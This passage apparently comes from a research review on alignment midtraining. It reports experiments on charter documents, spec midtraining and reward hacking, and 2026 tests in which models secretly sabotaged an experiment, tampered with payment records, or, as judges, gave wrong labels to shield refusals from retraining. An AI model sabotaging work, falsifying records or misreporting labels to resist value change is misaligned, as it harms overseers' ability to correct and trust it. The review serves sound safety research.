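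A second set of experiments tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Training on charter documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Worked examples in the documents also helped. In a related experiment with ambiguous fine-tuning, Gemma 3 12B chose the charter's crew 65% of the time after training on the usual documents, 37% after training on documents that described the rules without worked examples, and 22% without charter documents.

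The researchers saw similar limits with "Python 4", an invented programming language. Fine-tuning on four of its rules made the models less likely to use four others that they had seen only in documents. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. One model quoted charter phrases in its reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew.

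Baines and colleagues also checked model spec midtraining itself and closely reproduced the low misalignment rates using the released models and data. When they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that violated the spec, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it. At 20% contrary answers, the midtrained model was about as misaligned as the original Qwen. Qwen3 changed more gradually. The cheese result was less reliable, as only about half of the comparisons across six models and two values showed a clear benefit from combining the documents with the cheese conversations.

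These results deserve considerable weight because the researchers controlled the documents, the amount of training and the conflicts, but assigning crews is a simple task, and most conditions had only one training run. The standard example answers were each a single line with no explanation, unlike Anthropic's carefully reasoned advice. Adding short phrases about the charter made little difference in one small model, but nobody has run the same stress test on data like Anthropic's.

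### Mixed results from other document training

For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. The copies differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. After reasoning training, they were about equally aligned on most chat tests and indistinguishable on average in agentic ones. OpenAI used another group's fictional scenarios and no safety training afterwards, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it does show that documents about good AI behaviour are not enough by themselves. OpenAI had more success with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues,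 2026) reports that this improved behaviour well beyond the training domains.

In their review of the field, Baines and colleagues cite two further studies with mixed results. Cho and colleagues found benefits from constitutional midtraining in several settings, but these were weaker when models had to resist pressure or conflict. O'Brien and colleagues found that midtraining can shape what models learn later, though the effect depends on how the training is set up.

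Unrelated training can also weaken the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to consider animal welfare. It scored 77% on their test after training on documents and 40% after training on questions and answers, but the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After further training on 5,000 ordinary examples about other subjects, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7% respectively. Scores also varied with the model that wrote the documents. With the same template, they were 47% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Grok-4-Fast, though each figure may come from a single training run.

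In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the kind of training that Anthropic had excluded from its claims. Models that learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, can become harmful in other ways. Telling a model during training that such cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent the wider harm. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent it in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that portray reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under adversarial questioning. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without training on the documents.

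Documents did work when they linked reward hacking to ethical positions it had no prior association with. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training adds new associations more reliably than it overrides existing ones. Anthropic's stories may have to do some of both, since they compete with science fiction in which AI behaves badly.

### Failures still seen in summer 2026

Success on the original blackmail scenario has not eliminated agentic misalignment. Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in models from six companies, running each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 never sabotaged it secretly, but in 8 runs it interfered without permission and told the team. In another scenario, a company founder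 asks for help hiding a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8, and the newer Opus 4.8 in one. Because the researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, these counts do not reliably show how often failures occur in ordinary use or which company's models are safest.

One of the failures is directly relevant to generated training data. The researchers asked judge models whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions, using 18 transcripts in which the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of its judgements and Opus 4.8 in 74%. When the prompt said that the opposite label would have that effect, the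 error rates fell to 17% and 3%. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal and then chose the wrong label to protect that behaviour.

Judges from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, which the researchers chose because Claude models often treat them as morally important. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, but it then gave no valid label in 76% of its judgements, mostly because it refused to choose one. Anthropic's document pipeline is less likely to provoke this conflict, because it asks Claude to judge texts that support Claude's existing values. The risk is greater when a developer uses a model to filter data meant to change that model's values.
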